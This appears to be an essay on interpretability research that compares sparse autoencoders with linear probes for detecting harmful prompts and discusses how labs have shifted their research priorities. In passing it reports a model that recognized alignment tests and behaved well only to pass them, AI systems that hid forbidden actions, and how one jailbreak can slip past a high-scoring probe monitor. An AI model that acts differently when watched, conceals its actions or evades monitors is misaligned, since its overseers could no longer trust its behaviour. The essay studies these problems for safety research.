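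There is some evidence that methods that find planted problems also find natural ones. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and in tests of Claude Opus 4 it also found that some conversations drifted into a state of "spiritual bliss", which nobody had planted. But that agent works by holding conversations, so its success doesn't show that interpretability tools that find planted problems will find natural ones too.

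The image methods provide more direct evidence. One of the best at helping people identify planted triggers uses a classifier's activations to find natural images that will confuse it. Casper and colleagues tried it on nine cases in which earlier researchers had fooled a classifier by pasting one image into another. It found images that worked in all nine, and in most cases they resembled the ones already known. It also found new flaws. For example, a cat can make the classifier mistake an envelope for a carton. But nobody knows how many other natural flaws the method missed, so these results can't be used to calculate a detection rate like the ones for planted behaviours.

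## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

The sparse autoencoders in these audits came out of a large research effort. At first, researchers measured progress mainly by average scores, which improved. But when they compared autoencoders with much simpler tools on practical tasks, the simpler tools usually performed better.

### How researchers first scored autoencoders

From its list of feature strengths z, an autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations h as

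ĥ = b + Dz,

where D holds one direction for each feature and b is a constant. Training minimizes

E[|h − ĥ|² + λ × Ω(z)].

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes using too many features. Researchers compared autoencoders by reconstruction error, by the average number of features active on each token, and by how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on ĥ instead of h.

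An autoencoder can do well on all three without finding the features that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues showed this for reconstruction error using artificial data. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another experiment, with 128 known features, in which recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the autoencoder could use 50 features per input instead of 20.

Loss recovered can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 when the reconstruction replaces the activations and to 12 when zeros replace them. The loss recovered is 98%. Suppose also that the lowest achievable loss is 1.7 and that each tenfold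 increase in training compute removes 30% of the excess above it. The excess is 0.3 for the original model and 0.5 with the autoencoder, which is the excess of a model trained with about 27 times less compute.

Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the zero baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda replied that in practice it is hard to find the right curve for converting a given model's loss into compute.

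The average loss may rise only slightly even when many features are missing, because most features matter only occasionally. If a feature matters on one token in 10,000, losing it could raise the loss on that token by 5 and the average by only 0.0005. Bushnaq thought an autoencoder could miss half of the features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out a related problem with average scores for feature descriptions. To put numbers on their example, suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has 100,000 features, and 96,000 of them each respond to one particular pair of words and have perfect descriptions. The other 4,000 are uninterpretable and score zero, but they are active on every token and do all the reconstruction. The average description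 score is 96%. If one word-pair feature is active on each token, weighting the features by how often they are active lowers the score to 0.025%. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted score as well.

### Detecting harmful requests

The main experiment in *Negative Results* tested whether autoencoders help detect prompts from users with harmful intent, whether or not the model refuses. A linear probe on the raw activations can use any direction, so it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to be less likely to do this, and so to do better on unfamiliar data.

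They trained the probes on activations from the chat model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text but asked only how many words it contained. They used another 1,014 prompts of the same kind as ordinary held-out data. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the quoted text in capitals.

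The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction to see whether the reconstruction preserved the relevant information.

| | Training data | Held-out data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
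| Drop when using the reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop after training the autoencoder further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Probes on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did almost perfectly on held-out data but distinctly worse on shifted data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half of the gap between these probes and the linear probe.

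If the drops are differences in AUROC, a probe on the reconstruction would misrank about 1 pair in 20 on the shifted data, and the ordinary probe about 1 in 1,000. Someone who tested only on held-out data would have concluded that the reconstruction had kept nearly everything relevant to the task.

The autoencoder did help reveal an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. One of the features that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting those. Smith and colleagues removed this and other such differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The results therefore understate how useful the autoencoder was.

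### Looking harder for a baseline

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on a wide range of datasets, and probes on autoencoder features rarely won. According to Smith and colleagues, the exceptions were cases with badly corrupted labels and possibly cases with very little data. (Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two aren't fully independent.)

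Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoders repeatedly seemed to have an advantage, which disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. For example, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt beat ordinary probes in some settings, but those probes saw only one token. The autoencoders no longer consistently outperformed probes that used attention to combine information from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that they could spot accidental patterns in a dataset without autoencoders, by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

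Earlier successes with sparse autoencoders were harder to interpret because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, each study examined one example in detail, with baselines of varying quality. They also doubt that reconstruction error, which newer autoencoders had reduced, is a good guide to usefulness.

Comparisons of steering methods have similar problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of how well steering controls which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers in. Steering with a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and steering with autoencoder features scored 42.3. But the two methods intervened at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

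A few results favour autoencoders. One study found that they had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Another found that they made better classifiers for personal information, but not when the text was only in English.

### Was this a fair test?

Marks, who worked on the original auditing game, thought the probing experiments didn't show that autoencoders describe models badly. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not give probes that generalize much better. On this view, the experiments mainly tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

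A commenter in the same discussion explained how a feature could describe the model well but classify poorly. Suppose the model has its own concept of harm, which agrees with the dataset's labels on 98% of prompts. A feature that matches the model's concept perfectly will be wrong on the other 2%, so a probe trained on the labels can beat it. But the feature may be better at predicting what the model will do, so the commenter suggested testing that instead, for example by using each to predict whether the model will refuse.

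Nanda replied that a complete decomposition into clear concepts should have worked better, and that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Marks has the better argument about the probes that used only a few features. Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But the probes on the reconstruction could use every feature at once and still did worse, which is good evidence that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

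Marks preferred tasks in which a person's understanding of the features makes a difference. In one, a classifier had learned to infer people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers read the features it relied on and switched off those related to gender, without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, which made the result weaker evidence for harder cases, but still thought interpretability could help where suitable labelled data doesn't exist.

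### Finding things nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts nobody had thought of, and even their critics think this is their most valuable use. In a study of why models make things up, researchers happened to find features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with these features could replace the model's "I don't know" with an invented answer, or its answer to an easy question with "I don't know".

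A promising feature still needs testing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both were active when a prompt asked for the colour of grass, and both seemed to represent "green", judging by the texts that activated them most and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature seems to be about the codes programmers use for colours. When the prompt asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

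The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. They scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the top-activating texts, the average was 0.457, only slightly better than guessing. It improved to 0.355 when Claude was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The researchers had chosen groups that were hard to tell apart, so descriptions are probably more useful than this in general.

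### Two laboratories change direction

After the probing results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues described a broader change in the team's goals, from reverse-engineering networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe.

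They call a project's larger goal its North Star, and measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test they can run today. They would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting and linear probes, and develop complicated ones only when those fail. By this standard, reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor goal. Zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody knows what a smaller error lets people do.

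The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

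A proxy task can also test understanding. Nanda and colleagues count any prediction that could turn out false as such a task, such as predicting what will happen if someone changes a prompt or suppresses a direction. They want to judge full reverse-engineering by its results on tasks too, though they don't think it should stop.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude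 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

These reasons are mostly about urgency and would apply even if full understanding were achievable in the long run. The two teams also use tasks differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. Lindsey's team often starts with an interesting behaviour and tries many things until it understands what is going on.

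### The case for full reverse-engineering

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between this pragmatic approach and an ambitious one, which tries to understand networks completely from the bottom up. Gao defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the DeepMind post.

One argument for it is that partial understanding can't provide guarantees. The forum comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of being sure that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and expresses doubt that pragmatic work could ever change the situation as much as such a guarantee would. But nobody is close to one. Even for transformers that find the largest of four numbers, the short proofs gave loose bounds.

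*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to selecting interpretability research by task scores. Interpretability methods take extra work, but researchers judge them against methods that don't look inside the model. Researchers then keep the methods that beat this baseline, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with the tool beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark. But according to the essay, nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the descriptions may contain fabricated claims. Fraser-Taliente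 and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Using the tool this way is reasonable, as long as people treat its descriptions as leads to investigate.

Another objection is that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

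Cammarata argues more specifically that researchers can skip the autoencoder and use AI agents to run large numbers of experiments directly on a network's neurons and the connections between them. On this view, the failures of sparse autoencoders are weak evidence that networks can't be fully understood, because they may only show that researchers chose the wrong parts to study. Cammarata's evidence is stronger for individual neurons than for whole computations, so the approach is still unproven, but the probing results don't count against it.

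### What a task score leaves out

Success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is true. Subtracting a direction made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often. The natural explanation is that the model no longer recognized the tests, but Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction could have been mixed up with concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. They don't think this happened, but the 8% figure is consistent with both explanations.

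A task score can also mislead people about what has changed inside a model. Unlearning methods, for example, are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and looking at individual neurons helped to show how. A lower score on questions about cyberattacks should therefore not reassure someone worried that an attacker could recover the knowledge.

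Nanda and colleagues also warn against optimizing too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark but still miss real deception.

Even an excellent AUROC is an average over the chosen data. Suppose a probe ranks prompts that use one jailbreak below all others, but ranks every other harmful prompt above every harmless one. If 1 harmful prompt in 1,000 uses that jailbreak, the AUROC is 0.999, the same as the linear probe's score on the shifted data. An attacker who finds the jailbreak will use it every time. AUROC also measures only ranking, while a monitor needs a threshold. If unfamiliar prompts raise all the scores by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but harmless prompts may start to score above the threshold.

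Testing on held-out data can catch a probe that has memorized its training examples, but held-out data contains the same accidental patterns as the training data. If Smith and colleagues hadn't noticed the question marks, a probe that detected them could have done well on both sets. The shifted data exposed a weakness that the held-out data hadn't, but it covered only two new jailbreaks, which the researchers picked from those they already knew. The strong baseline showed that the autoencoder wasn't needed for this task, but not that the linear probe is safe to rely on, since both could miss the same attack.
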